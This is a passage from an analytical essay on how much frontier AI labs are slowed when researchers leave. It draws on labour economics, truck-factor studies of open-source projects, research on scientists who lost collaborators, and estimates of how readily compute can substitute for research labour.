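Labs also fill vacancies by moving people between teams. A transferred researcher needs less time to learn the job than an outside hire, but their old team loses a member, so the lab is still one researcher short until it fills that post. The transfer can still be worthwhile if the work the lab drops is less important. A lab inside a larger company, such as Google DeepMind, can replace the researcher it lost by bringing in an engineer from a part of the company that doesn't work on frontier models.

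### When a worker leaves the field

To find out what the whole field loses when somebody stops doing AI research, we need to know how many new people the departure draws in. The usual supply-and-demand model gives an answer. Let D be the elasticity of demand for researchers, the percentage by which labs cut jobs when pay rises by one per cent. Let S be the elasticity of supply, the percentage by which the number of people willing to do the work rises. If L people work in the field and one withdraws, labs compete for those who remain and pay rises by w per cent. It stops rising when the jobs that labs cut and the people who newly join add up to the one missing worker:

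(D + S) × w × L/100 = 1

The fall in employment is the number of jobs cut, D × w × L/100, which equals:

D / (D + S)

With D at 1 and S at 0.5, the field loses 0.67 of a worker. With S at 2, it loses 0.33, because higher pay draws in more people from elsewhere. If D and S are equal, it loses half a worker. *What does economics tell us about replaceability?*, a post by 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice to people who want to do good, derives the one-half figure from a diagram for the reverse case, where somebody joins a field. These figures are averages. Most single departures won't change any lab's offers, but occasionally one will lead a lab to raise pay or cut a position.

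The formula describes the whole field, not a single lab. A small employer in a competitive market can hire as many people as it likes at the going rate, so its S is practically infinite and a departure doesn't reduce its headcount in the long run. Each lab can therefore replace the people who leave it while the field as a whole still shrinks.

The elasticities of demand (D) and supply (S) for frontier researchers are hard to estimate. Pay is a modest part of a lab's spending, which suggests that D is low. At Anthropic, the value of staff use of Claude, at the prices customers pay, overtook personnel costs excluding share awards in April 2026 (Rai, in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*). A lab in that position won't cut many research jobs because researchers cost ten per cent more. But if Claude can do more of their work, the lab has an alternative to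 paying more, and D rises. S is low over a year, because it takes longer than that to become a frontier researcher, and higher over a decade. If D is 0.3, each departure leads to a net loss of half a worker when S is 0.3 and a sixth of a worker when S is 1.5.

### The replaceability debate

The replaceability argument began as career advice. If you turn down a job, somebody else will take it, so the difference you make by accepting is the gap between your work and theirs. Applied to a job that does harm, this seems to mean that leaving achieves nothing. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, called that a misuse of the argument in a comment on Kuhn's *Replaceability arguments are overblown*, and said that his organisation had never claimed it. Kuhn accepts counterfactual reasoning in general but finds the replaceability argument built on it highly suspect.

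In the formula, a departure leaves the number of researchers unchanged only if D is zero, meaning labs will pay whatever it takes to keep their numbers up, or if S is infinite. A fixed number of posts with a queue of equally good applicants has the same effect, and 80,000 Hours thinks medical school places work roughly like this. But an employer may hire everyone who meets a high standard and still not find enough people, in which case each departure reduces the staff by nearly one person. The post suggests this is true of GiveWell, a charity evaluator that has said suitable staff are hard to find, and credits Kuhn with a similar point about the trading firm Jane Street.

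Frontier labs probably resemble the medical school for junior posts and GiveWell for senior ones. Plenty of capable graduates would like to work at Anthropic, but juniors now make up only 9 per cent of its technical hires. Todd (2015), in *'Replaceability' isn't as important as you might think (or we've suggested)*, says that when someone turns down a skilled job, it often stays empty because no suitable substitute exists, and that 80,000 Hours therefore gives the replaceability argument less weight than it used to. The case is stronger still when an AI researcher resigns, because the lab loses someone who already knows how it works.

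Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, has pointed out that people choose work for its effect on the world as well as for pay. 80,000 Hours uses this to argue that the supply of charity workers is inelastic, so that adding or removing one person changes the number employed by more than half a person. The same would apply to a lab whose staff came for its mission, because higher pay would attract few extra people like them. But money also attracts researchers to AI labs. A source told Axios that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has worried about new recruits who come for the money rather than the mission. Recruits drawn by pay should make the elasticity of supply, S, larger and each departure easier to replace, at least in numbers.

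For all the labs together, h is roughly S/(D + S), reduced as before for delay and quality. If S/(D + S) is one half, and each replacement delivers 0.4 of their potential output in the first year after allowing for delay and quality, h is about 0.2, half of what a single lab would expect.

### What limits hiring

Contracts can add months to the wait for a new hire, through either a non-compete clause or a long notice period that the employer pays the leaver to spend at home. Suppose lab A hires from lab B as before, but the new hire must wait six months before starting. A's h for the year falls from 0.67 to 0.17. The researcher does no frontier work during those months, so the clause meant to protect lab B also slows the labs as a group.

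California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, has refused to enforce almost all employee non-competes since the nineteenth century, so a researcher can leave one lab on Friday and start at another on Monday. English courts do enforce a non-compete if it goes no further than the employer reasonably needs, so Google DeepMind may be able to hold researchers in London to one. Confidentiality law applies in both places. Apple is suing OpenAI, which employs more than 400 former Apple employees, and alleges that OpenAI used internal Apple codenames to get confidential information out of job candidates (Axios).

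Visas affect where a lab can hire from as well as how long it waits. The United States caps new H-1B work visas for private companies and allots them by lottery, but someone already counted under the cap can change companies without re-entering the lottery. Universities are exempt from the cap, so a foreign researcher on a university's H-1B usually has to enter the lottery to join a lab. These rules favour hiring from rivals, which helps the group least. The O-1 visa, for people of extraordinary ability, has no cap, so the best-known researchers can use it instead. Visas matter more than they used to because the share of industry's AI researchers who come from China rose by 3.8 percentage points, and the share from India by 2.0, over the period the Becker Friedman Institute describes.

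Retention pay makes it expensive to hire from a rival. OpenAI's British arm had 110 staff on average in 2025 and spent £258 million on them, about £2.3 million each, mostly in salaries and share awards (Ingham (2026), *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025*). Employees usually gain the right to share awards in stages over several years, known as vesting, and lose whatever has not vested if they leave. At the end of June 2026, Anthropic's outstanding stock options were worth $98 billion more than it would cost to exercise them, and about $48 billion of that was not yet both vested and exercisable, according to figures in IBTimes UK. The hiring lab has to make up for whatever a researcher would forfeit, and may still fail if it can't also offer enough computing power or a say in what gets built.

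A stock-market listing weakens this hold on people whose awards have vested, because they no longer need to stay on good terms with the company while they wait for a chance to sell. Under the terms in Anthropic's filing, certain eligible holders can transfer up to 10 per cent of their covered securities from the first day of trading and a further 35 per cent after the 2026 annual results.

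## How far colleagues make up for a loss

Colleagues restore part of whatever hiring leaves undone, and that part is team redundancy, c in the formula. It is usually smaller than the share of the leaver's tasks that somebody else knows how to do. People who take on extra work put off some of their own, and some of them get less done because they relied on the leaver's help. Allowing for both:

c = g(1 − d) − e

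Here g is the share of the work still missing after hiring that colleagues take over, d is the value of the work they put off as a fraction of what they take over, and e is the fall in their own output from losing the leaver's help, as a fraction of the same missing work. All three cover the same period as h.

Suppose a researcher's post stays empty for a year. Planned experiments and the upkeep of shared code made up 60 per cent of the work, and colleagues can take over four fifths of that. The other 40 per cent was deciding what to try next, and colleagues can take over only 30 per cent of that. The share they take over, g, is therefore 0.48 + 0.12 = 0.6. To make time, they put off other work worth half as much, which reduces the gain to 0.3. Four close collaborators, each as productive as the leaver, now also get 5 per cent less done, which subtracts another 0.2. The net share made up,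 c, is 0.1.

c can also be negative. If a new hire restores half of the leaver's own work but gives collaborators none of the help the leaver gave, the missing work halves while the collaborators' loss stays the same. e then doubles to 0.4 and c falls to −0.1, which means that colleagues lose more output than they recover.

The elasticity, a, already accounts for the chips the leaver no longer uses, so c should count only what colleagues do with their own time.

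A lab could estimate g by listing each person's tasks and noting who else has done them in the past six months. Holidays and parental leave offer a rough check, because the lab can see which work stops when somebody is away. A short absence makes the team look better covered than it is, though, since some tasks wait for the person to come back. Outsiders don't have these lists, so they have to rely on measurements of how concentrated knowledge is in software projects, which bear on g, and on studies of people who suddenly lost a collaborator, which bear on e.

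### What stays when someone leaves

When a researcher leaves, the team keeps the code in its shared repository, along with automated tests, written instructions and records of past experiments, including the failures. A colleague who already does the same job makes up for the loss even better. The team mostly loses knowledge that nobody wrote down, such as why it chose a particular setting, which surprising results are probably bugs, and which idea deserves the next large experiment. Experiment logs record the results of a run but seldom the reasons for doing it.

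A team's leader can be partly replaced. Someone else can run the meetings from the next day, but may need months to learn whose estimates are too optimistic or to win enough trust to cancel a popular project.

Programmers seem to agree that documentation helps when colleagues leave. In *A Novel Approach for Estimating Truck Factors*, Avelino, Passos and colleagues (2016) asked developers of popular open-source projects what would help if they lost their main contributors. Documentation came up 36 times, an active community 15 times, and automated tests and readable code 10 times each. Only five answers mentioned paid staff, but few of these projects have any. One developer objected that the real danger is the loss of institutional memory, which no automatic measure can detect unless all of a project's communication is public.

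People who stay also forget their own work. A developer of the programming language Clojure told Avelino and colleagues that once code has aged enough, the person who wrote it has to relearn it. A lab may therefore lose very little when someone who wrote a stable piece of software three years ago leaves. It loses more when someone leaves halfway through an experiment, because the most useful knowledge about the experiment is recent and often still in that person's head.

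### The truck factor

The truck factor is the number of people whose exit would stall a project. The name refers to their being hit by a truck, but a resignation has the same effect on the work. A truck factor of one means the project depends on a single person.

Avelino and colleagues calculate it from the record of who changed which file. They first score how well each developer knows each file:

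Score = 3.293 + 1.098·FA + 0.164·DL − 0.321·ln(1 + AC)

FA is 1 if the developer created the file and 0 otherwise, DL is the number of changes the developer has made to it, and AC is the number everyone else has made. A developer counts as one of the file's authors if their score is at least 3.293 and more than three quarters of the file's highest score. The program then removes the developer who is an author of the most files, and repeats this until fewer than half of the files have an author left. The number of people removed is the truck factor.

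The score gives a lot of credit to whoever started a file. If one developer creates a file and changes it ten times, and a colleague changes it twenty times, the creator scores 5.05 and the colleague 5.80, so both count as authors. Some developers complained about this credit because the method listed founders who had long since moved on.

Of the 133 popular projects in the 2016 study, 65 per cent had a truck factor of one or two. The core of Linux, the operating system, had the highest at 57. Homebrew, a tool for installing software on Apple computers, has a truck factor of 250 if all its files are counted, because thousands of people have contributed small installation recipes. Without the recipes, it is two. A large lab's total could be misleading in the same way if hundreds of people know some part of the code but only a couple understand the software that keeps a big training run going.

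A low truck factor doesn't mean a project is about to collapse. When Avelino and colleagues asked whether losing the people they had identified would cause trouble, developers on 24 of 62 projects agreed, those on 6 partly agreed and those on 27 disagreed (the other five answers were unclear). Most who disagreed thought somebody else could take over.

Evidence from real departures suggests that they were a little optimistic. *On the abandonment and survival of open source projects* (Avelino, Constantinou and colleagues, 2019) examined 1,932 popular projects, of which 57 per cent had a truck factor of one. In 315 of the projects, every main developer had stopped contributing, and only 128 of those (41 per cent) survived by finding a new main developer. One new person was enough in 86 per cent of the rescues, and 64 per cent of the rescues came within a year.

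These rescues involved both hiring and redundancy. In 52 per cent of the surviving projects, all the new main developers had contributed before the loss. In 41 per cent all were newcomers, and in 7 per cent the group was mixed. Existing contributors alone therefore saved about 67 of the 315 projects, or 21 per cent. This share corresponds to c, and the newcomers correspond to h.

Less popular projects recover less often. In *Myth*, Nourry, Kondo and colleagues (2024) repeated the analysis on 36,464 projects, most of them far less popular, and found that 89 per cent had lost all their main developers at least once. Only 27 per cent of those attracted a new main developer. Neither the number of contributors nor a project's age reliably predicts survival. In the larger sample, survivors had more contributors and were older when the loss came, while in the earlier study they had slightly fewer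 contributors and were younger.

Both studies probably understate how well a company would cope. They count someone as gone after a year without a contribution, and some of those people return. Volunteers also have no duty to rescue a project, whereas a lab can pay people to take over right away. One developer of IPython, a programming tool with paid staff, said that if its four main people left, the project would hire more. The 2019 study cautions against applying its results to closed software. Truck factors may also become harder to interpret as AI writes more code, a problem that *The Impact of Generative AI on Code Expertise Models* (2025) investigates. A project can also slow down badly without stalling, and a truck factor doesn't measure that.

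### People who lost a collaborator

Economists have again studied deaths to measure how a departure affects the people left behind. *Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2008) studied 112 eminent American life scientists who died suddenly at 67 or younger, while still active in research. It followed 5,267 pairs of a star and a co-author, and compared these co-authors with similar scientists whose star collaborators had lived.

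After the star died, the co-authors' output, weighted by journal standing, fell by 5 to 8 per cent and did not recover. The fall grew over time and became statistically distinguishable from zero only after three or four years. Azoulay and colleagues suggest that co-authors took a while to use up the star's last ideas, and that many felt the loss only when they next had to apply for a grant.

The loss of skills that the team needed and could not replace explains only part of the fall in co-authors' output. Their output also fell on papers they wrote without the star, and recent or frequent collaborators did not suffer significantly more than others. Closeness of subject mattered more, with a fall of 12.2 per cent among the quarter of co-authors whose topics overlapped most with the star's. The collaborators of especially well-cited stars lost more, but those of especially well-funded stars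 did not. These findings suggest that the co-authors had mainly lost a source of ideas.

Co-authors at the star's own institution fared no worse than those elsewhere. Working in the same building may still matter, because other effects could have offset the greater harm of losing a nearby colleague. The institution may have helped these co-authors through the loss, or they may have been competing with the star for laboratory space and gained some of it.

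Each star had 47 co-authors on average. If the 5 to 8 per cent loss applies to all of them, together they lose the output of 2.4 to 3.8 average co-authors, on top of the papers the star would have written. A lab would lose only its own staff's share of this. But e could be large for a researcher whose ideas dozens of colleagues rely on.

Most people who leave a lab aren't stars, so *Team-Specific Capital and Innovation* (2018) is a better guide to the usual case. Jaravel, Petkova and Bell linked American patents to tax records and identified 4,714 inventors who had died at 60 or younger. They then compared 14,150 surviving co-inventors with 13,350 people whose co-inventors were similar to the inventors who died but had not died themselves.

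Eight years after an inventor's death, their surviving co-inventors earned 4 per cent less than they otherwise would have, and their citation-weighted patents were down by 15 per cent. As with the star scientists, the gap opened gradually. Inventors at the same firm who had never shared a patent with the person who died had no comparable losses. Most of the lost patents were ones the survivors would have made with their former partner, and the losses were larger when the two had worked together more closely.

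Jaravel and colleagues attribute the loss to team-specific capital, meaning the skills, experience and knowledge that are useful only within a particular collaboration. For example, two people who have worked together for years know what the other will check without asking, and which disagreements are worth having. The data fit better with partnerships becoming more valuable over successive projects than with some pairs simply suiting each other from the start. The survivors can therefore build new partnerships, but each one takes years to become as good as the old.

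These figures allow a rough estimate of e. Each inventor who died left about three co-inventors. If all four were equally productive, the co-inventors' losses of 15 per cent each add up to 0.45 of one person's output by the eighth year. If the loss grows linearly, it is about 2 per cent each in the first year, or 0.06 in all. For an ordinary leaver, e is therefore nearly negligible when estimating the slowdown over one year, but not over the long run. The loss probably arrives sooner at a frontier lab, because ideas there go from proposal to result in weeks or months, much faster than in patenting or grant-funded biology.

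### Departments and fields

*Bombs, Brains, and Science* (Waldinger, 2016) compares the effects of losing people and losing facilities on whole university departments in Germany. The Nazi government dismissed Jewish scientists, and Allied bombs later destroyed many university buildings. Neither event had much to do with how productive a department had been, which makes the comparison possible. Losing 10 per cent of its human capital lowered a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations in the short run, and the reduction lasted. Losing 10 per cent of its physical capital lowered output by 0.05 standard deviations, and output later recovered. The dismissal of star scientists did much more damage.

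The four-to-one ratio doesn't carry over to a modern lab, because training a frontier model takes a great many chips, whereas a theoretical physicist in 1940 could work in a borrowed room. The persistence of the departments' losses is more informative, because it means that neither new appointments nor the remaining staff made up for them. *War and Science in Ukraine*, which reviews the evidence, likewise concludes that research recovers more easily from damage to buildings and equipment than from the loss of scientists.

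This is compatible with Jaravel and colleagues' finding that most coworkers were unharmed, because a department's output includes what the missing people would have produced, while the studies of coworkers measure only those who remain. Jaravel and colleagues cite earlier work by Waldinger on the same dismissals, in which scientists who lost a co-author of average quality published 13 per cent less in physics and 16.5 per cent less in chemistry, with no wider effect on the rest of the university. So a department may lose only the leavers' own work, for years, and a good deal of their closest collaborators' work. In a department of 100 equally productive people, losing one person reduces output by 1 per cent. If three collaborators each produce 15 per cent less, the department's output falls by only another 0.45 per cent, even though the loss seriously affects those three.

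A whole field can even be better off after a loss. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, studied the narrow subfields of 452 eminent life scientists after the scientists died. They defined each subfield by the subject matter of its papers, which let them include researchers who had never worked with the scientist who died. Collaborators published 20.7 per cent fewer papers in these subfields. The earlier study found a much smaller fall of 5 to 8 per cent, but it counted co-authors' papers on every topic, and some collaborators may have moved to other subjects.

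Non-collaborators published 8.6 per cent more, which fully offset the collaborators' decline within five years. Most of the newcomers came from other fields and had not been competing with the star. They drew on different earlier research, and their papers were unusually likely to become influential. Non-collaborators published about 38 per cent more papers that reached the top 1 per cent by citations. Outsiders had apparently been reluctant to challenge the star, and they were slower to arrive where the star's close collaborators controlled funding or journals.

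Something similar could happen inside a lab. When a senior researcher who committed a team to one approach leaves, colleagues may be able to try ideas they had given up proposing. That would raise c, perhaps even above one in the long run. But Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying their results to fields such as particle physics, where equipment is so expensive that a few large teams do all the work, and frontier AI resembles particle physics in this respect. Outsiders to a lab also can't see its code or unpublished results and have far fewer chips, whereas an outside biologist can read the star's papers and apply for a grant.

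### When a team leaves together

Losing ten people from across the lab and losing a team of ten can give the same s but very different values of c. Suppose three people understand each piece of a lab's work. If a random 10 per cent of the staff leave, only 0.1 per cent of the work loses all three. If a random half leave, 12.5 per cent does. But if the three people who understand one system leave together, nobody understands it, even though they may be only 0.3 per cent of the staff. Random departures are dangerous mainly where only one person understands each piece of work, because losing 10 per cent of the staff then leaves 10 per cent of the work with nobody who understands it.

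After half the staff leave, the other half may still understand seven eighths of the work, but they don't have time to do twice as much of it.

Groysberg, Lee and Nanda (2008), in *Can They Take It With Them?*, studied star stock analysts who moved between investment banks. On average, the stars' performance dropped as soon as they moved and stayed lower for at least five years. The drop was greatest for those who moved alone and those who joined a weaker firm, while those who joined a stronger firm did about as well as before. Some of the stars' earlier performance had evidently come from their colleagues and the old firm's resources, even though an analyst's work looks highly individual.

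*Teams and Bankruptcy*, by Baghai, Silva and Ye, finds the same pattern among inventors. Those who depended on a team produce fewer and less influential patents after their company goes bankrupt. But former collaborators often move to a new firm together, and those who do become more productive.

When a star leaves alone, the code, data and colleagues that part of their output depended on stay behind, so the lab may recover some of that output by having somebody capable work with them. A team that leaves together takes its habits of working with it, and the old lab has to rebuild them from nothing. But the people who would have missed a team member most have also gone, so e includes only the losses of people outside the team who relied on its work.

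### Choosing a value for a lab

A lab should be more resilient than the groups in these studies. Its researchers share code, records and a goal, and a manager can reassign a departing researcher's project the same day, whereas nobody could order a professor at another university to continue a dead colleague's research. People who resign can also spend their last weeks handing over their work, and may answer questions afterwards, although someone who has joined a rival probably shouldn't.

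Rapid growth makes it harder for colleagues to make up for a loss. Where more than half the staff have joined within a year, as has probably happened at Anthropic, many colleagues are still learning their own jobs. Secrecy between teams would also lower g, because people can't take over work they have never been allowed to see.

Suppose an ordinary researcher leaves a well-staffed team, and colleagues can take over 60 to 90 per cent of the work, including what they do with the help of AI agents, but put off other work worth 30 to 50 per cent as much. The gain is then 0.30 to 0.63. The first-year loss to collaborators is 0.06 of the leaver's output, which is 0.1 of what is still missing if hiring has restored 40 per cent. Subtracting that from the gain makes c about 0.2 to 0.5. The inputs for g and d are guesses, and a lab could easily find from its own records that they are wrong.

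The most productive people are harder to cover for, and harder to replace, because an average researcher produces so much less. In the lab of 1,000 with lognormal output and σ at 1, each of the top ten does about nine times as much as the average researcher. An average colleague who spends the whole year on a star's projects restores about a ninth of the lost output and does none of their own work. Several colleagues could restore more if the projects divide up neatly, but they may not if the star's main contribution was choosing the projects. In that case, the star's collaborators may lose output as well.

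| Who leaves | Plausible c in the first year |
| --- | --- |
| One ordinary researcher from a well-staffed team | 0.2 to 0.5 |
| One of the ten most productive researchers | −0.2 to 0.2 |
| A whole team that alone understands its work | 0 to 0.2 |
| Half the lab at once | 0 to 0.2 |

The last three ranges are rougher than the first. Losing a team that runs something everyone else depends on, such as the software for large training runs, could push c well below zero until someone else learns to run it. Over several years, c for an ordinary leaver might rise or fall, because colleagues gradually learn the missing work while the harm from broken partnerships grows.

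## How much progress depends on researchers rather than compute and data

A lab that loses researchers keeps all its chips and data, and it can make up some of the lost work by hiring replacements and having colleagues cover. How much the rest of the loss slows the lab depends on two numbers: a, the elasticity of algorithmic progress with respect to research labour, and q, the share of the lab's progress that comes from better methods. No lab has published either number, but spending, prices and the speed of past progress give rough values.

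### A production function for AI research

Economists use production functions to describe how inputs combine into an output. A common choice for AI research has a constant elasticity of substitution:

Research effort = (b·L^m + (1 − b)·K^m)^(1/m), with m = 1 − 1/ε

L is research labour and K is experimental compute, each measured relative to its level before anyone leaves, so both start at 1. b is labour's share of the lab's spending on the two, and ε is the elasticity of substitution between them. If ε is very large, chips can replace people almost completely. If ε is zero, each researcher needs a fixed amount of compute, and more of one is useless without more of the other. If ε is 1, the formula becomes L^b × K^(1−b).

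Whitfill and Wu, in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated ε from 27 firm-years of data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese lab DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They assumed that each lab picks the cheapest mix of people and compute for the research it wants to do. The way the mix shifts when prices change then gives ε:

ln(K/L) = constant + ε × ln(wage / price of compute)

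The elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers, ε, is 1 if labs give each researcher 10 per cent more compute when researchers become 10 per cent more expensive relative to compute. Whitfill and Wu estimated ε at 2.58 (standard error 0.34), which means labs would give each researcher 28 per cent more. Compute had become much cheaper relative to researchers, and labs had bought so much more of it that wages fell as a share of their spending. Firms behave this way when compute can do some of researchers' work.

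Whitfill and Wu also tried a version that replaces raw compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a lab can run (its research compute divided by the compute it uses to train its models). Using the same data, they estimated ε at −0.10. A negative value is impossible in theory, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that researchers and experiments are useless without each other.

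The two results differ because a unit of compute became cheaper while a near-frontier experiment became more expensive. Each new generation of models used several times as much compute as the last, so the cost of an experiment close to that size rose faster than wages. As this cost rose, labs spent less on people relative to experiments, which suggests that they couldn't easily replace experiments with careful thought. If they could have, they would have bought fewer experiments and spent relatively more on people.

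The data are too limited to settle which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute, so they assumed that every lab in every year used a third as much compute for research as for training, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. If the ratio is wrong by a constant factor, neither estimate is affected. But if it changed over the years, both could be wrong, and the estimate for near-frontier experiments could be badly wrong, because the assumption holds the number of those experiments constant. The assumption also puts the same training compute figures on both sides of the equation for near-frontier experiments, so the close fit of that version means little. The headcounts include operations and product staff, and some of the wages come from job adverts and salary websites. The model also treats all researchers as equally good, so it can't show what happens when the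 best ones leave.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) calls the findings inconclusive, both because of the quality of the data and because nobody knows whether larger training runs require larger experiments. Whitfill and Wu are among the paper's nine authors.

Some evidence suggests that researchers need large-scale experiments to develop or properly evaluate some advances. A researcher told Forethought that training on human feedback works for GPT-3 but may not improve the much smaller GPT-2, in which case nobody could have developed it on small models alone. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho describes experiments that compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. At 10^15 operations of training, the transformer needed 6.3 times less compute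 for the same result. At 30 times as many operations, it needed 26 times less. Researchers who tested only the smaller models would have badly underestimated the transformer's advantage.

But researchers developed the transformer on models much smaller than today's, and it still works in today's models. If labs could learn nothing about large models from small experiments, they would have had to find new methods at each new size. A lab without enough compute for large experiments could also study somewhat smaller models, accepting less capability in exchange for faster learning. The true ε therefore probably lies between the two estimates.

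Cunningham and colleagues suggest that labs measure how much progress depends on researchers rather than compute by giving teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute. Since that would be expensive, they also propose asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

### Small losses and large ones

When only a few researchers leave, ε hardly matters. A lab that spends well gets as much from the last dollar it spends on salaries as from the last dollar it spends on chips, because otherwise it would move money from one to the other. If salaries are a third of the research budget, 1 per cent more labour costs a third of 1 per cent of the budget, so it must add about a third of 1 per cent to research effort. For small changes, a therefore equals labour's share of spending. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate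 that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models.

The production function shows what happens as losses grow, with b at one third and compute unchanged:

| Researchers lost | Fall in research effort, ε = 2.58 | ε = 1 | ε = 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 0.33% | 0.33% | 0.34% |
| 10% | 3.4% | 3.5% | 4.6% |
| 50% | 18% | 21% | 44% |
| 90% | 38% | 54% | 89% |

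I use 0.1 in place of Whitfill and Wu's −0.10 because the formula only works with a positive number. Losing half the researchers reduces effort by 18 per cent if compute replaces people easily, and by 44 per cent if it hardly replaces them. The report's formula gives the same results when a is 0.29 and 0.82, respectively.

The more severe a lab's compute bottleneck, the less it gains from hiring many more researchers and the more it loses when many leave. In the production function, an ε of 0.1 represents a severe bottleneck. Doubling the staff then adds less than 5 per cent to research effort, because the new researchers have no compute for their experiments, while halving the staff cuts research effort by 44 per cent, because nobody is left to use half the chips well. With ε at 2.58, doubling the staff adds 30 per cent and halving it cuts research effort by only 18 per cent.

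Researchers repeat some of each other's work, so research effort isn't quite the same as progress, but the formula already includes that overlap in c.

The one-third share may be out of date. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* puts OpenAI's spending on research and development compute at about $5 billion in 2024 and a projected $9 billion in 2025. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on all compute in 2026, roughly three times as much as in 2025. If its spending on research compute also triples while its research payroll doubles, a labour share of one third would fall to one quarter.

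Labour's share of spending can also misstate how much labour matters. If a lab has to raise everybody's pay to attract one more researcher, it will stop hiring while an extra researcher is still worth more than their salary, and the spending share will understate labour's importance. If the lab can't get as many chips as it would like, extra chips are worth more than they cost, and the spending share will overstate labour's importance. Frontier labs probably face both constraints.

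### What researchers and forecasters expect

The researchers who told Forethought that compute was the main constraint also estimated how much extra research labour would speed up AI progress. In March 2024, the interviewers asked these five current or former employees of leading AI companies to imagine that 30 digital copies replaced each person at their company, each thinking 30 times as fast, while compute for experiments and training kept growing at its usual rate. They thought that with this 900-fold increase in research labour, AI progress might go between 2 and 20 times as fast.

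If 900 times the labour doubles the pace of progress, the average elasticity is 0.10, and if it increases the pace twentyfold, the elasticity is 0.44. If b is one third, those answers correspond to an ε between about 0.6 and 1.2, and losing half the researchers would reduce research effort by 20 to 23 per cent. That range is much narrower than Whitfill and Wu's estimates allow. The answers covered progress as a whole, including the gains from bigger training runs, so ε for research alone is probably a little higher.

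The interviews can't settle the matter, because they covered five people whom the interviewers knew through their professional networks, and those five disagreed widely. One expected the company to make three years' progress in two years, and another expected sixty years' progress in three. Much of the disagreement was about how much compute better thinking could save. One researcher thought that choosing experiments almost perfectly wouldn't be much better than choosing them as competent people already do. Another thought a few experiments are worth far more than the rest, so a company with more thinking time could run more of the valuable ones.

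The interviews also suggest that a lab that loses staff would probably fall behind in small experiments and fine-tuning before it fell behind in its largest training runs. The time it takes to write the code usually limits small experiments, and one researcher said that fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model, is short of talent more than compute. Large runs depend more on chips, and labs remove most bugs at small scale before starting them.

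The AI Futures Project's *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* implies a higher value of a. It compares two imagined companies with the same total compute. NormalCorp has a year to work, while SlowCorp has a week and about 250 times less labour. The author guesses that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year to match SlowCorp's output. A tenfold fall in output from 250 times less labour implies an average elasticity of about 0.42. Part of that fall comes from SlowCorp's lack of above-average researchers, so the elasticity for the amount of labour alone is somewhat lower.

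Critics of the thought experiment replied that labs have adapted to their actual ratio of people to chips. SlowCorp would struggle with today's methods, but a company used to having few people and many chips would have automated its routine tests and learned to train models in a day. By the same reasoning, a sudden walkout should slow a lab more than a gradual decline to the same headcount, because the remaining researchers would have no time to change how they work.

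If researchers and chips only work well together, a sensible lab keeps them in proportion, and so ends up at a point where losing researchers slows it a lot but adding more hardly helps. The thought experiment's author doubted that current labs could be at such a point, because the compute used in AI research has grown more than ten-millionfold since 2012 without making either people or chips useless. But that growth went largely into bigger models, so the number of near-frontier experiments per researcher may have changed much less.

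Forecasts of what would happen if labs lost compute but kept their researchers provide another check. One forecaster expects a fivefold cut in compute to halve the speed of algorithmic progress, which means that speed rises with compute to the power of 0.43. The survey answers behind this forecast, collected for *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress, imply a power of about 0.32 for the number of researchers. That is close to a third, although it already allows for researchers repeating each other's work.

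In a simulation with the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, cutting all of a lab's research and development compute tenfold, including the compute for final training runs, slows progress about sixfold (80 per cent range 3.5 to 8). By comparison, losing nine tenths of the researchers with ε at 1 only about halves the speed of algorithmic progress. The simulation mostly covers a future in which AI does much of the research, so cutting compute also removes many of the researchers. It also gives experimental compute most of the weight from the start, based on a poll of AI researchers.

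Labs' spending suggests that they consider experiments important. Epoch AI estimates that only about $500 million of OpenAI's $5 billion in research and development compute in 2024 went on the final training runs of released models such as GPT-4.5. The other 90 per cent went on scaling experiments, basic research, synthetic data and similar work. The exact split is uncertain because the estimate combines reports of OpenAI's total compute spending with Epoch AI's own estimates of each released model's training cost, but Cunningham and colleagues cite similar ratios for Chinese companies.

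This spending pattern fits the view that experimental compute is scarce. It also means researchers decide how to use nine tenths of these chips. If the people with the best research taste leave, the lab keeps using the chips but tests worse ideas. The production function doesn't capture this loss because it includes only the quantity of compute.

If a lab loses up to a tenth of its research labour, a reasonable central value for *a* is one third, with a plausible range of 0.2 to 0.5. If it loses half or more, the range should extend to about 0.8, because people and experiments may be strong complements.

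### Where data fits in

Estimates of algorithmic progress usually include gains from better data, because cleaning the training text saves compute, as changing the model's design does. Ho thinks better data may account for most of the measured progress. He relies partly on an argument by Beren Millidge, who points out that labs have replaced raw web pages with heavily processed and often artificial text aimed at the tasks they care about.

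Training a small model on the outputs of a larger one shows how much compute the right data can save. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 per cent of the larger model's capabilities with about 3 per cent of the compute used to train that model. Gains of that size, repeated over several years, would help explain why labs need so much less compute than before, even though model designs have changed only modestly.

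Some of this progress doesn't depend on the lab's own researchers. OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, including practice environments in which models learn by trial and error, and Surge AI, a data supplier, had revenue of more than $1 billion by August 2025. Suppliers keep delivering when a researcher resigns. If, for illustration, a quarter of the measured algorithmic progress came from bought data that needed no research, a q of 0.5 would really be 0.375. Cunningham and colleagues found almost no estimates of what labs spend on data. Labs also need skilled staff to decide what data to buy, check whether it helps and mix it with their other data.

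Data can also be a bottleneck that adding people or chips doesn't quickly remove. One of Forethought's interviewees gave robotics as an example, because robots have to collect much of their data in the physical world. The value of a is lower in such fields because researchers spend much of their time waiting for results. Language models depend less on this kind of data, though their dependence may grow as labs train them for longer tasks outside software.

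### How much of progress is algorithmic

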